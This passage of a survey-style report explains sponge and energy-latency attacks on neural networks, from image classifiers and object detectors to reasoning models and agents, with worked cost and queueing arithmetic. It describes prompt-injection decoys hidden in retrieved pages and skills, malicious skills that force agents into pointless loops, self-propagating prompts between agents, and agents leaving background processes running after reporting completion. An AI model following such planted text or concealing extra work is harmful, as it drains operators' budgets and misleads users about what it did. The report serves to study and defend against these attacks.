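where μ and *v* are the mean and variance recorded in training, β is the learned shift and ε is a tiny constant. In common networks, θ is negative more often than positive. Suppose it is −0.1. If a flat image gives responses between −0.05 and 0.05, all of them stay active. If a detailed image gives responses spread evenly between −2 and 2, only about half do.

On ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, ordinary photographs had an average density of 0.592. Almost uniform images, made by drawing each pixel's value from a very narrow range, reached 0.710, while the two older methods of Shumailov and colleagues reached 0.668 and 0.672. The almost uniform images beat both older methods on three of seven models and came within 0.03 of the better one on the other four. They also took almost no time to make, while the older methods needed between 23 and 136 minutes per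 image.

The images also worked on models other than the one used to choose them, so an attacker may only need to be able to submit a picture. But Müller and Quiring measured density, not energy or time. A rise from 0.592 to 0.710 means 20% more active neurons, which adds no work on a chip that doesn't skip zeros. They also note that uniform images are common in some settings, such as underwater photography, so a device can lose part of its savings without an attack.

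### Spiking networks

Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested spiking neural networks, whose energy use depends much more directly on the input. Each neuron adds up incoming signals and sends out a pulse, or spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. Chips designed for these networks use almost no energy when no neuron spikes, which makes them attractive for always-on, battery-powered sensors.

The July 2026 study tested three networks, which recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures. Altering each input individually raised the number of synaptic operations, in which a spike travels along one connection to another neuron, by factors of 1.5, 1.6 and 2.6. The predicted class stayed the same for at least 98% of inputs. Finding the best alteration took from about one second to four minutes per input on a data-centre GPU, which is far too slow for a live sensor.

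A more practical attack applied the same alteration to every input, which an attacker could do by tampering with a sensor driver or placing a light in the camera's view. This raised the number of operations by only 9% to 24% and lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points, a drop an operator might notice. The attacker needs the network's parameters to calculate either kind of alteration.

The researchers estimated energy by multiplying the number of operations by a published figure for one chip, rather than measuring it on the chip. By this estimate, the fixed alteration made the gesture network use an extra 0.8 millijoules per inference. At one inference a second, that is about 7 watt-hours a year, less than half of what a typical phone battery holds. The drain would matter mainly for devices that have very small batteries or run many inferences a second.

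### Extra boxes in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image. YOLO, a popular family of detectors, produces a fixed number of candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, and discards those with low scores. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the rest.

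If *n* candidate boxes reach this last step and none overlap enough to be deleted, the procedure makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 200 million for 20,000.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, first tried to slow down YOLO's network itself, where most activations were already non-zero. When that failed, they targeted the later step that filters the detector's candidate boxes. They calculated a single pattern that an attacker could add to every frame of a video. It raises the scores of boxes that the detector would normally discard and shrinks the boxes so that fewer overlap, and it is designed to keep the real objects detectable. Processing time rose by 45%, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate video test, processing speed fell from about 40 frames a second to 16.

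Slowing the detector more makes the attack harder to hide. When Shapira and colleagues stopped trying to preserve detection of the real objects, 19,200 candidates reached the duplicate-removal step, but the detector found only 18% of the real objects. An operator would be more likely to notice the missed objects than a modest delay.

Shapira and colleagues describe the worst-case work as factorial, which would grow far faster than the count above. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, found that it is quadratic, both in their analysis and in their timings. For large numbers of boxes, they model the time as

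*T* = *s*(*C*² + *BC*),

where *C* is the number of candidates, *B* is the number that survive and *s* depends on the hardware. Since *B* can't be larger than *C*, preventing deletions can at most double the time. Their attack therefore ignores overlap and simply creates as many confident candidates as possible.

The researchers tested the attack on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer often used for detecting objects in real time. The median time to process an ordinary image was 16.4 milliseconds with one YOLO model and 11.5 with a smaller one. The attack increased these times to roughly 213 and 127 milliseconds, about 13 and 11 times as long. With the larger model, more than 90% of the altered images each produced over 20,000 false objects, out of a possible 25,200.

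The main experiments in both studies used white-box access and changed the digital image directly. A real attacker would also need to alter the image between the camera and the detector, or reproduce the pattern physically. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box setting seems impractical, and present the attack as a reason to design more robust models. The results from a small device also may not carry over to powerful GPUs, because these spend so little time removing duplicates in normal use.

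### Why a late answer is dangerous in a vehicle

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 23 centimetres in 16.4 milliseconds and about three metres in 213 milliseconds. Even if the detector finds a pedestrian, a late answer gives the pedestrian's old position and leaves less room to brake. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the detector can process fewer than five, the system must drop most of the frames or fall further and further behind.

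The car could slow down or stop whenever its detector is late, which is safer than driving on old information. But an attacker could then make it stop whenever they chose, perhaps in fast traffic.

There is less evidence about whole vehicles than about detectors. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) cites an attack called SlowTrack that raised the crash rate of camera-based driving systems to 95% in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues list other attacks on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and on cooperative perception, in which vehicles share what their sensors detect. One of these alters the shared data to give non-maximum suppression more work, so in principle another participant could carry out the attack without tampering with the victim's camera.

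*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have designed white-box attacks for predefined environments or very specific types of model. A 13-fold slowdown of one detector on one device therefore does not reliably predict how much an attack would slow a different detector or device.

### Training a model to be expensive

All these attacks require someone to alter the inputs. In sponge poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with training, so that even ordinary inputs take more energy to process. Cinà and colleagues first described it in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2025. In their main scenario, a company pays an outside firm to train a model, then checks the model's accuracy but not its energy use.

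Besides reducing the loss as usual, the attacker rewards the model for having more active neurons on a chosen share of the examples. Training then minimises

(loss on all examples) − λ × (active neurons on the chosen examples),

where λ sets the strength of the attack. Training needs a smooth measure, so the attacker counts a neuron with activation *a* as *a*²/(*a*² + σ). With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 counts as 0.99 and an activation of 10 counts as almost exactly 1. Making an active neuron stronger therefore earns almost nothing, and training concentrates on the silent ones.

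This choice of measure mattered. When Cinà and colleagues instead used the measure from *Sponge Examples*, which rewards large activations, energy use never rose by more than 1%. In one case, accuracy fell from 77% to 19%.

A strong attack using the researchers' own measure raised energy use by 22% to 57% across two network designs and three image datasets. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the clean models' accuracy, and sometimes improved. In the most extreme case, the attack raised a model's energy use from 63% to 98% of what the chip would use without skipping zeros, which nearly eliminated the chip's advantage. Tampering with 5% of the training updates worked about as well as tampering with 15%. Further training with the reward reversed could repair a model, but doing it well took about as many resources as training a new one.

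This attack requires more access than ordinary data poisoning because the attacker has to change the training updates, not just add bad examples to a dataset. An outside training firm could do this, as could a participant in federated learning, in which many devices calculate updates to a shared model. Cinà and colleagues left open whether someone who controls only a few training examples could achieve the same effect.

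Their energy figures come from a simulated chip. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried the attack on real phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, using small networks designed for mobile devices. On a phone with a newer processor, a long test used 16% of the battery with a clean model and up to 21% with a poisoned one. On an older processor, which has less hardware for speeding up neural networks, the test used 16% and up to 19%, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from that result. They suggest that newer chips may be more vulnerable because they rely more on such savings.

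The phones' current and voltage readings give less support to this conclusion. On the newer processor, the most heavily poisoned model drew about 12% more power after the warm-up period but finished about 9% sooner, which works out to only about 2% more energy. For a weaker version of the attack, the same calculation gives 4% less energy than the clean model, even though the battery display showed a larger drain. The phone also overheated and slowed down during the tests, which makes the runs harder to compare. The simulations show that sponge poisoning can cancel the benefit of skipping zeros, but these measurements leave it unclear how much extra energy a phone would use.

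## How are language models and agents pushed into runaway work?

An attacker can make a language model do far more work by getting it to generate more text, as some sponge examples did with translation models. In one experiment, prompts of about 60 tokens produced an average of 17,000 tokens of output. Agents are even more exposed because they call a model many times for one task, and each call can increase the computation the next one needs.

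### What a request costs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, a study of attacks on reasoning models, approximate the cost of serving one request as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where κ is the average cost of processing a token, including hardware time and energy. The attacker directly controls only the input. The other two terms depend on how the model responds.

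Providers that charge by the token usually charge more for everything the model generates than for input. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lists prices of $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. At those prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer costs about 20 cents. A 10,000-token reasoning trace adds $2.70, and the customer may never see the trace because several providers hide it.

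Attention adds computation that grows with the square of the sequence length. Generating *g* tokens after a prompt of *n* tokens takes about *gn* + *g*²/2 comparisons in each full attention layer. With a 100-token prompt, that is 600,000 comparisons for 1,000 generated tokens and 202 million for 20,000. The longer request has about 18 times as many tokens, including the prompt, but requires about 340 times as many comparisons.

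These comparisons are a small part of the work on short requests. By the usual count of operations in a standard transformer, they equal the rest of the work on a token only when the number of tokens before it is about six times the number of values the model uses to represent each token. For a model that uses 8,192 values, that happens at about 49,000 tokens. The simple formula is therefore reasonable for most requests but too low for very long ones. Later tokens also take longer because the server has to load a larger key-value cache from memory for each of them.

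The person who sends an expensive request may pay nothing extra for it. If they have a flat monthly subscription, the provider covers the cost of longer reasoning. If they use a free chatbot that a company built on a model it rents by the token, that company pays.

### Overthinking, drift and learned stopping

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of excessive generation. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and can still stop normally, but it writes far more than is useful, such as by repeatedly checking a correct result. In unbounded drift, neither the task nor the usual stopping behaviour reliably controls what the model generates, and the model may repeat itself in a loop. Length alone does not separate the two, since a loop that hits a cap after 2,000 tokens is drift, while a relevant trace of 20,000 tokens may be overthinking. Overthinking can turn into drift.

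Drift is possible because a language model learns from examples when to stop. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the one that marks the end of the output. Training makes this end token likely where the training texts ended, but does not guarantee that it will become likely after an unusual prompt.

Small changes in the probability of the end token can greatly change output length. If the end token had a constant 1% chance at each step, outputs would average 100 tokens. At 0.01%, they would average 10,000.

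In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how long short prompts could keep Phi-3, a small open model, generating text. They trained a second program to write prompts, rewarding it for the length of Phi-3's output. The outputs averaged 2.7 times the model's context window, the longest text it is designed to handle, and in 46% of trials Phi-3 was still generating when it reached the experiment's token budget. A simpler search, restricted to prompts of three to seven word-like tokens, averaged 1.4 context windows. Phi-3 was continuing raw text in these tests, and a chat assistant, which has extra training in ending its turn, may stop more reliably.

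Once a model starts repeating itself, it tends to continue. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that after a model has repeated a passage, the probability that it will do so again rises quickly. Other researchers have traced part of this to induction heads, attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Some see repetition as a fallback when the model has no plausible continuation.

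The causes of overthinking are less clear, because it can look like an extreme version of useful work. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training with rewards for correct answers encourages reasoning models to check their work repeatedly. A problem with no consistent answer can keep them checking for a long time. The researchers used an automated search to alter ordinary maths problems so that the stated facts no longer fitted the question. Across four reasoning models, this lengthened outputs by up to 26.1 times on MATH, a set of competition problems.

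### Decoys in the pages a model reads

In the attack that Kumar and colleagues call OverThink, the attacker puts a decoy, an unrelated problem that takes a lot of reasoning, into a web page, document or code repository that an application will later retrieve. The attacker does not need to send the model anything directly. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning trace and then answers the user's question as usual. The bank in the earlier examples uses a language model to read merchants' correspondence, so a merchant could hide a decoy in an attachment. The bank would receive a normal answer but pay for the extra reasoning.

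This is a form of prompt injection, but the attacker wants the answer to stay correct so that nobody investigates. The text around the decoy problem gives the model a reason to solve it without telling the user.

Problems that people find hard are not necessarily the best decoys. Across three reasoning models, Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for questions from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 for a set of quantum problems. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because they try again after each failed check.

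The main experiment tested nine models on 350 questions from three datasets, with one general-purpose decoy added to the source texts. The decoy increased the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 from 570 to 7,150 tokens (13 times) on one set of factual questions and from 160 to 7,440 tokens (46 times) on another. The second ratio is larger mainly because those questions normally need so little reasoning. In both cases, the decoy was about 330 tokens long and caused roughly 7,000 tokens of extra reasoning.

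Other models were less affected. A Mistral model's reasoning grew only about threefold on the first set of questions, and DeepSeek-R1's at most doubled on a set of longer logic tasks. Accuracy usually changed by less than ten percentage points. The largest drop was for Claude 3.7 on murder mysteries, from 80% to 66%, or about seven questions out of 50.

A decoy adds little to the cost of one answer, but a decoy on a popular page affects every application that retrieves it. With GPT-5, each question in the first set took about 3,050 extra tokens, or 3 cents at the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give. If applications used the page for 10,000 answers, a single edit to it would add about $305 in costs. An attacker can also write a decoy to suit a particular page and use another model to refine it. Decoys made this way raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens, 27.7 times the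 normal amount.

Kumar and colleagues also put decoys into code repositories and into skills, the instruction files that users install to extend an agent. They tested three coding agents on tasks such as writing a small game. Decoys in skills had the largest effect, increasing the amount of reasoning by a factor of 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, which was running the Kimi K2.6 model. The finished programs passed all their tests. Decoys in ordinary code increased Claude Code's reasoning by a factor of only 1.1.

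Newer models were no more resistant. With the decoy present, o3-mini generated 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 generated 3,610, which cost about 1 cent and 3.6 cents respectively at the prices Kumar and colleagues list. Claude models showed a similar rise, from 1,710 tokens for Claude 3.7 in early 2025 to 3,900 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Newer models may reason more about everything, so these totals are better evidence of cost than of vulnerability.

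Three commercial and open-source filters for prompt injection flagged none of the decoys, which contain no forbidden content or strange strings. Having another model paraphrase the retrieved text cut reasoning to 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal length, but accuracy was only 40% to 50%, compared with 60% without an attack. Every accuracy in that test is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that it used very few questions.

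### Searching for prompts that run on

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a customer who sends prompts directly to a model and sees only the text it returns, not its parameters or probabilities. A search program submits a 20-token prompt, counts the tokens in the output, and uses the count to choose the next prompts.

The researchers tried this on eight models in mid-2025 and counted the search as a success when an output passed 4,000 tokens. The search succeeded within a budget of 10,000 tokens for four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and within 100,000 for the others. The most expensive example they give cost 44 cents. The 4,000-token threshold is low for a reasoning model, though. Liu and colleagues found that problems from a 2024 US mathematics competition took an average of about 12,000 tokens, so an honest student's question could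 easily exceed it.

Prompts found for one model rarely worked on unrelated ones. Li and colleagues optimised prompts for a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, then tried them on other models. Other versions of Llama produced fewer than 800 tokens, while models from a different family with the same fine-tuning often produced more than 4,096. The researchers conclude that the weakness probably comes from fine-tuning rather than from the original design, which fits the view that models learn when to stop.

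Decoys and broken maths problems transfer between models better than odd strings of tokens do. A decoy optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than a decoy optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. This type of attack may transfer better because all capable models interpret a long problem in the same way, while an odd string of tokens exploits a quirk of one model's training.

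Li and colleagues attacked their own servers to measure the effect on a service. They report that on a server with 16 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, five hostile requests a minute raised response times by up to 100 times and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. In some cases the service failed completely. They only summarise this result, but they give detailed measurements for smaller machines.

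One test server had four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model from 2018, and ran a language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers sent ten hostile prompts a minute and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per output. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so around 40 were soon running at once. Their key-value caches filled the memory, and after the 80th prompt many requests failed or timed out.

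Capping outputs at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference on this server, and even a cap of 256 left it much slower. These results reflect the server's very low capacity more than the effect of caps, since ten 256-token outputs a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second. The server ran a general-purpose library rather than software designed to serve many users.

The kind of excess ThinkTrap causes is also debatable. Zhang and colleagues list it under overthinking, while Li and colleagues describe generation that may never end. The outputs repeated the same ideas in different words, and a detector for repeated four-token sequences gave little protection.

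### Short puzzles and their share of a server

ReasoningBomb trains a language model to write the hostile prompts. Measuring each prompt's success directly would slow the training, since the better a prompt works, the longer the target takes to finish. In one test, this time grew from 23 seconds to 191. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the target model's internal numbers after it has read the prompt. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given two new puzzles, the network picked the one that led to longer reasoning 71% of the time.

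This produces short, readable puzzles, which the researchers tested on ten models, eight of them reasoning models. Prompts in the most effective set averaged 180 tokens and led to an average of 18,759 tokens of output, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. Another set, with prompts of about 60 tokens, led to 17,096, or 287 tokens of output for each token of input. Average output for the most effective set ranged across models from 2,688 tokens for Kimi K2, which does not produce a separate reasoning trace, to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 24,700 tokens and GPT-5 about 6,800, but those figures come from only 15 prompts each.

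The specialised training adds less than these ratios suggest. Puzzles that a small model wrote without that training led to 13,904 tokens, about three-quarters of the attack's total. The competition maths problems mentioned above, which are legitimate questions, led to nearly two-thirds of that total.

How much of a server an attacker can occupy depends on the share of hostile requests and on their cost. Suppose *N* requests arrive, a fraction *p* of them hostile. An honest request uses an average amount of compute *c*, and a hostile one uses *kc*, where *k* is the cost ratio (the same quantity as the compute ratio introduced earlier). The hostile requests use *pNkc* in total and the honest ones (1 − *p*)*Nc*. Dividing the first by the sum of the two, *N* and *c* cancel, and the hostile share of compute is

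*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With one request in ten hostile and a cost ratio of 16, the share is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.9), or 64%.

Liu and colleagues measured this share on a simplified server with eight Nvidia A100 chips. They replaced up to 10% of 100 simple factual questions with prompts from their attack, and repeated the test with four caps on output length. The results below are for 10% hostile requests. The cost ratios come from solving the formula for *k*.

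| Output cap (tokens) | Hostile share of compute | Implied cost ratio | Fall in honest requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 28.5% |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 44.7% |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 49.8% |

A lower cap on output length reduces the cost ratio because it cuts off the long outputs that attacks cause and leaves most short answers intact. It would also cut off long answers that honest users need.

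The experiment was small, and the results are somewhat noisy. If honest requests had used the same amount of compute in every run, the last column would match the second. It does at the lowest cap, but at the highest cap honest throughput fell by 50% instead of 64%. Honest requests in that run must have taken about five seconds each, compared with seven in the run without an attack. A few unusually long answers among 100 questions could explain the difference. At the same cap, a mix with 1% hostile requests spent 20.7% of its compute on them, which implies that a hostile request used 26 times as much compute as an average honest one. That mix contained only one hostile request, however, so the result depends heavily on a single prompt.

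The choice of honest traffic matters even more. Simple factual questions need little reasoning, so hostile requests seem to use a lot of compute by comparison. If the honest users had been asking competition maths questions, the hostile requests would have produced outputs only about 1.6 times as long on average, and one hostile request in ten would have taken only 15% of the compute. Services that mostly handle short requests but allow very long ones are therefore the most vulnerable.

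The puzzles were hard to detect. Liu and colleagues tested three checks together on outputs from one model, Qwen3-32B. The first flags prompts with unusual wording, the second asks GPT-4o whether the prompt looks malicious, and the third asks GPT-4o the same about the first 2,000 tokens of the output. Together they flagged 1.6% of the attack prompts and 1.1% of the ordinary maths problems, so they could barely tell the two apart. The same checks caught every prompt from two older attacks, one using meaningless strings and the other very long instructions.

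GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared, so a newer judge might do better. The third check also ended long before the excess was obvious in these outputs, which averaged almost 20,000 tokens.

### From test servers to commercial services

The simplified server in *ReasoningBomb* processes one request at a time, so everyone behind a hostile request has to wait. Commercial servers process many requests together, so other users' requests can continue during a long output. Hostile requests may take just as large a share of compute, but a provider with spare machines would notice a higher bill before an outage.

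Scale also protects large providers. Suppose a service receives 100,000 legitimate requests a minute and limits each account to ten. An attacker would need about 1,100 accounts, all sending at the limit, to make up 10% of the traffic. If a company runs its own model and receives 90 legitimate requests a minute, an attacker could reach the same share with one account under the same limit.

None of the three teams tried to overload a commercial service, for good ethical reasons. They sent such services a limited number of prompts and measured the length of the output. Providers reveal little about how they schedule long requests or which accounts they investigate, so outsiders can't tell how much these defences would reduce the effect. Most of the tested models date from 2025, and by December 2026 the leading companies had replaced them. Fable 5.2 had replaced even Fable 5, the newest model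 in Kumar and colleagues' comparison.

The two teams' tests of each other's attacks give another reason for caution. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb increased o1's reasoning by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with 14.6 for their own attack, OverThink. When Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on ten models, OverThink produced less than half as many tokens as ReasoningBomb on average and had little effect on DeepSeek-R1, but it produced more than ReasoningBomb on GPT-5. Each team used a setting that suited its own method. Kumar and colleagues required the model to answer a separate question correctly, while Liu and colleagues favoured short prompts. The large multiples in either study are therefore better read as what can happen to a particular model than as typical results.

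### Why agents can cost more than any single answer

After each call to the model, an agent may run a tool, such as a web search or a program, and add the result to the text that the model reads next time. If the first call reads *c* tokens and each later call reads *a* more than the one before, then *T* calls read a total of

*Tc* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2

tokens. Take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 per call. Over 50 calls, it reads 2.95 million tokens. A cap of 1,000 tokens on each answer would limit its output to 50,000 tokens but do nothing about the input. Doubling the number of calls to 100 raises the total to 10.9 million, or 3.7 times as much.

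In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that exploits this growth. They wrote a malicious skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can install skills from a public registry. The skill returns the information the user asked for, but first makes the agent go through several rounds of pointless verification. If the agent makes a mistake in a round, it has to repeat that round. Many genuine online services also require several steps to log in or verify a request, so the agent has little reason to refuse.

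The researchers ran the skill with three commercial models and compared the results with normal requests to the same agent. Input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's input went from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens, while its output rose only from 267 to 1,273. The estimated price of the request rose from 2 cents to 29 cents. A cap on answer length would not have stopped this, because none of the answers was long.

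About 90% of that input was text the provider had already processed and cached. Providers usually charge less for cached text, but Dong and colleagues calculated costs at the full price, so 29 cents is an upper limit. The discount does not reduce the number of repeated tokens the agent sends.

Results for the other two models show how much depends on the agent's behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Flash soon wrote a short program to do the pointless work, and its input stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 times the normal level however demanding the verification became. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 5.1 times the normal input in the hardest version, at a cost of about $1 instead of 19 cents. It still did not return the right result, so an operator who looked only at successful tasks would miss that expense.

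Whether the user notices runaway work depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may show only a brief progress message. If the agent runs on a schedule, nobody may be watching, although the calls still appear in logs and on the bill. Dong and colleagues switched off scheduled runs to avoid large charges, so their figures don't include an attack that repeats every hour.

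They tested only one agent program and did not measure how much each part of the attack contributed. Dong and colleagues cite two 2026 studies with similar findings. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, messages from a malicious tool kept an agent making costly calls while its final answer stayed correct. AgentDoS found flaws in how agents manage resources during a task.

Retries can cause the same growth without an attacker. If a tool fails at random half the time, an agent that retries until it succeeds needs two attempts on average. At a failure rate of 95% it needs 20, and if the tool is permanently broken, the agent continues until something else stops it. Each failed attempt also adds an error message to the text that the model must read on the next call.

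Zhang and colleagues note that agents with access to an operating system may start background processes that have no clear condition for ending. Such a process keeps using the server after the agent reports that the task is complete. Token limits don't stop it because it generates no tokens. They also describe LeechHijack, an attack that adds the attacker's own computing tasks to an agent's work, at the victim's expense, while the agent's outputs continue to look normal.

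Agents that exchange messages can also trigger runaway work in one another. Zhang and colleagues describe CORBA, a 2025 attack in which a prompt gets each agent that receives it to pass it on to others. Suppose each message leads to an average of *b* new ones. If *b* is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *b*) messages, which is ten when *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1.1, the expected number of messages in the 50th round is already 117, and it keeps growing. If two agents always reply to each other, *b* is exactly 1, so even an exchange of thanks can go on indefinitely. Limiting the length of each message reduces the computation in each round, but not the number of rounds.

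## What does overload do to a shared service, and how often does it happen?

On a shared server, one person's long request makes other people wait. The delay can be disproportionately long for the extra work, because it depends on how much requests vary in length as well as how many arrive.

### How a few long requests delay everyone

Suppose requests reach a server at random, one every two seconds on average, and the server handles them one at a time in order of arrival. If each takes exactly one second, the server is busy half the time and requests wait an average of 0.5 seconds before it starts on them. If 1% of requests instead take 50 seconds, the average request takes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49 seconds. The server is then busy about 75% of the time, and the average wait rises to about 25 seconds.

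Both waits follow from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory:

*W* = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

where *W* is the mean wait, λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[*S*²] is the average of the squared service time, and ρ is utilisation. In the first case, *W* is 0.5 × 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5 seconds. In the second, E[*S*²] is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,500 = 25.99, and *W* is 0.5 × 25.99 / (2 × 0.255), or 25.5 seconds.

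The formula squares service time because a longer request both delays more new requests and delays each of them longer. A 50-second request occupies the server 50 times as long as a one-second request, so a new request is 50 times as likely to arrive during it. The new request then waits 50 times as long for it to finish, an average of 25 seconds instead of half a second. In this example, one new request in four arrives during a long request. Dividing by 1 − ρ accounts for the other requests already in line.

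More traffic alone would lengthen the wait much less. If every request took one second and enough arrived to keep the server equally busy, the mean wait would be about 1.5 seconds. Utilisation would be 75% in both cases, so an operator who watched only that figure could not tell them apart.

### What batching changes

Language model servers usually process requests in batches, generating one token for each request at every step. Loading the model's parameters from memory takes up much of each step, but the server does it once for the whole batch, so batching raises capacity.

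In an idealised version, the server divides its capacity equally among all requests in progress. A request that would take *s* seconds alone then takes *s*/(1 − ρ) on average. With the same 1% of long requests, a one-second request finishes in about 3.9 seconds, compared with 26.5 seconds in the single-file queue. Long requests still slow the others, but only by adding to the server's total load.

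This protection lasts until the batch runs out of room. In the earlier example, a model needs a third of a megabyte of key-value cache per token and runs on a server with space for about a million tokens. Suppose ten requests arrive each second, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer that takes 20 seconds to generate. About 200 requests are then in progress at any time, and together they hold around 300,000 tokens.

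If 1% of requests lead to 30,000-token answers that each take ten minutes, about 60 of them would be in progress at once, holding 960,000 tokens in memory. Together with the ordinary requests, they would need more memory than the server has. Here too, length adds to the load in two ways, because a longer answer stores more tokens and keeps them for longer.

When a server runs out of memory, it can refuse new requests or make them wait, which brings back the single-file queue. It can also delete a cache and recompute it later, but that adds work when the server has the least spare capacity. The small ThinkTrap test server, for example, ran out of memory.

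### Retries and overload that outlasts its cause

When a request fails or takes too long, the person or program that sent it usually tries again. If a program makes up to four attempts and all fail, the server receives four times the normal traffic. The attempts multiply when several layers of software retry. With three layers that each make up to four attempts, one click can cause 64 calls to the system at the bottom.

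Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone. Suppose a server can complete 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Programs abandon an attempt after ten seconds and make up to four attempts, but the server still processes the abandoned requests in order. If a brief fault causes a backlog and the wait in the queue exceeds ten seconds, every answer arrives too late, so programs make all four attempts and traffic rises to 320 requests a second.

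Repairing the fault does not help, because the server can still complete only 100 requests a second. The queue will shrink only if the operator stops the retries or cuts new requests from 80 a second to below 25. Engineers call this a metastable failure. The same ordinary traffic can leave the service working or failing, depending on what happened earlier.

OpenAI (2026) describes a related failure on 20 April. A temporary fault exposed a lack of spare capacity in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. Retries, caching and routing then amplified the overload and kept the service from recovering smoothly, so the disruption lasted about an hour and 40 minutes. Some users had to log in again. Among other repairs, OpenAI plans to stop backend errors from triggering unnecessary logins, which add work to an already overloaded system.

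Ordinary internet services fail in the same way. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that a months-old bug, extra traffic and reduced capacity together overwhelmed Microsoft's servers in November 2026, during recovery from an Outlook outage.

### Who pays for denial of wallet

Extra work costs money even when it doesn't slow the service. The provider pays for it under a flat subscription, at least until the customer reaches a usage limit. The account holder pays for it under metered access through an API, the interface that lets other programs use a model.

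An API key is a secret code that identifies the paying account, so anyone who steals one can spend its owner's money. At the GPT-5.5 Pro price of $270 per million output tokens, ten requests a minute, each producing 20,000 output tokens, would cost $54 a minute, or about $78,000 a day. A large provider would hardly notice that much traffic, and the owner might first learn of the theft from the bill.

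The security company Sysdig documented a theft of this kind in *LLMjacking* (2024). Attackers stole cloud credentials through a vulnerable web application and used them to access cloud-hosted language models. Sysdig estimated that a victim could face charges of more than $46,000 a day, though no victim reported such a bill. The attackers apparently wanted to resell the access, so the victim's loss was a side effect.

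A prepaid account limits the loss, but the service stops when the credit runs out. Customers faced this risk without any attack in November 2026, when OpenAI's payment system had trouble with some US business cards. OpenAI warned that API requests might fail once a prepaid balance ran out, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), a third-party log of the company's status updates.

### Attacks on record

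The best-supported cases of hostile overload are floods of network traffic. SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* reported that OpenAI attributed ChatGPT outages in November 2023 to traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack". The hacker group Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility.

DeepSeek's disruption in January 2025 is harder to interpret. On 27 January, just after its assistant overtook ChatGPT in Apple's chart of free apps, the Chinese company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. Existing users could still log in, according to the company's statement, quoted in The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. The disruption lasted several days.

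DeepSeek did not specify what kind of attack it faced. Security experts consulted for TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service* could only list possibilities. Better evidence came from the security company NSFocus, which detected waves of DDoS attacks against an address linked to DeepSeek on 25, 26 and 27 January, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025).

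An independent observer therefore supports DeepSeek's claim that it was under attack. Neither company said how much of the disruption came from the attacks and how much from the rush of new users. Limiting registrations doesn't show which mattered more, since it reduces both hostile accounts and genuine demand.

### Demand surges and internal faults

OpenAI's postmortems, the explanations it publishes after some outages, mostly describe internal faults. Even its clearest case of excess demand had an internal cause. On 10 February, paid ChatGPT users got more errors than usual for about 105 minutes because demand exceeded the capacity of one group of servers running GPT-5.2. Engineers had earlier moved some of that capacity, and it had not fully recovered (OpenAI, 2026). The company restored service partly by rejecting some requests and disabling some retries.

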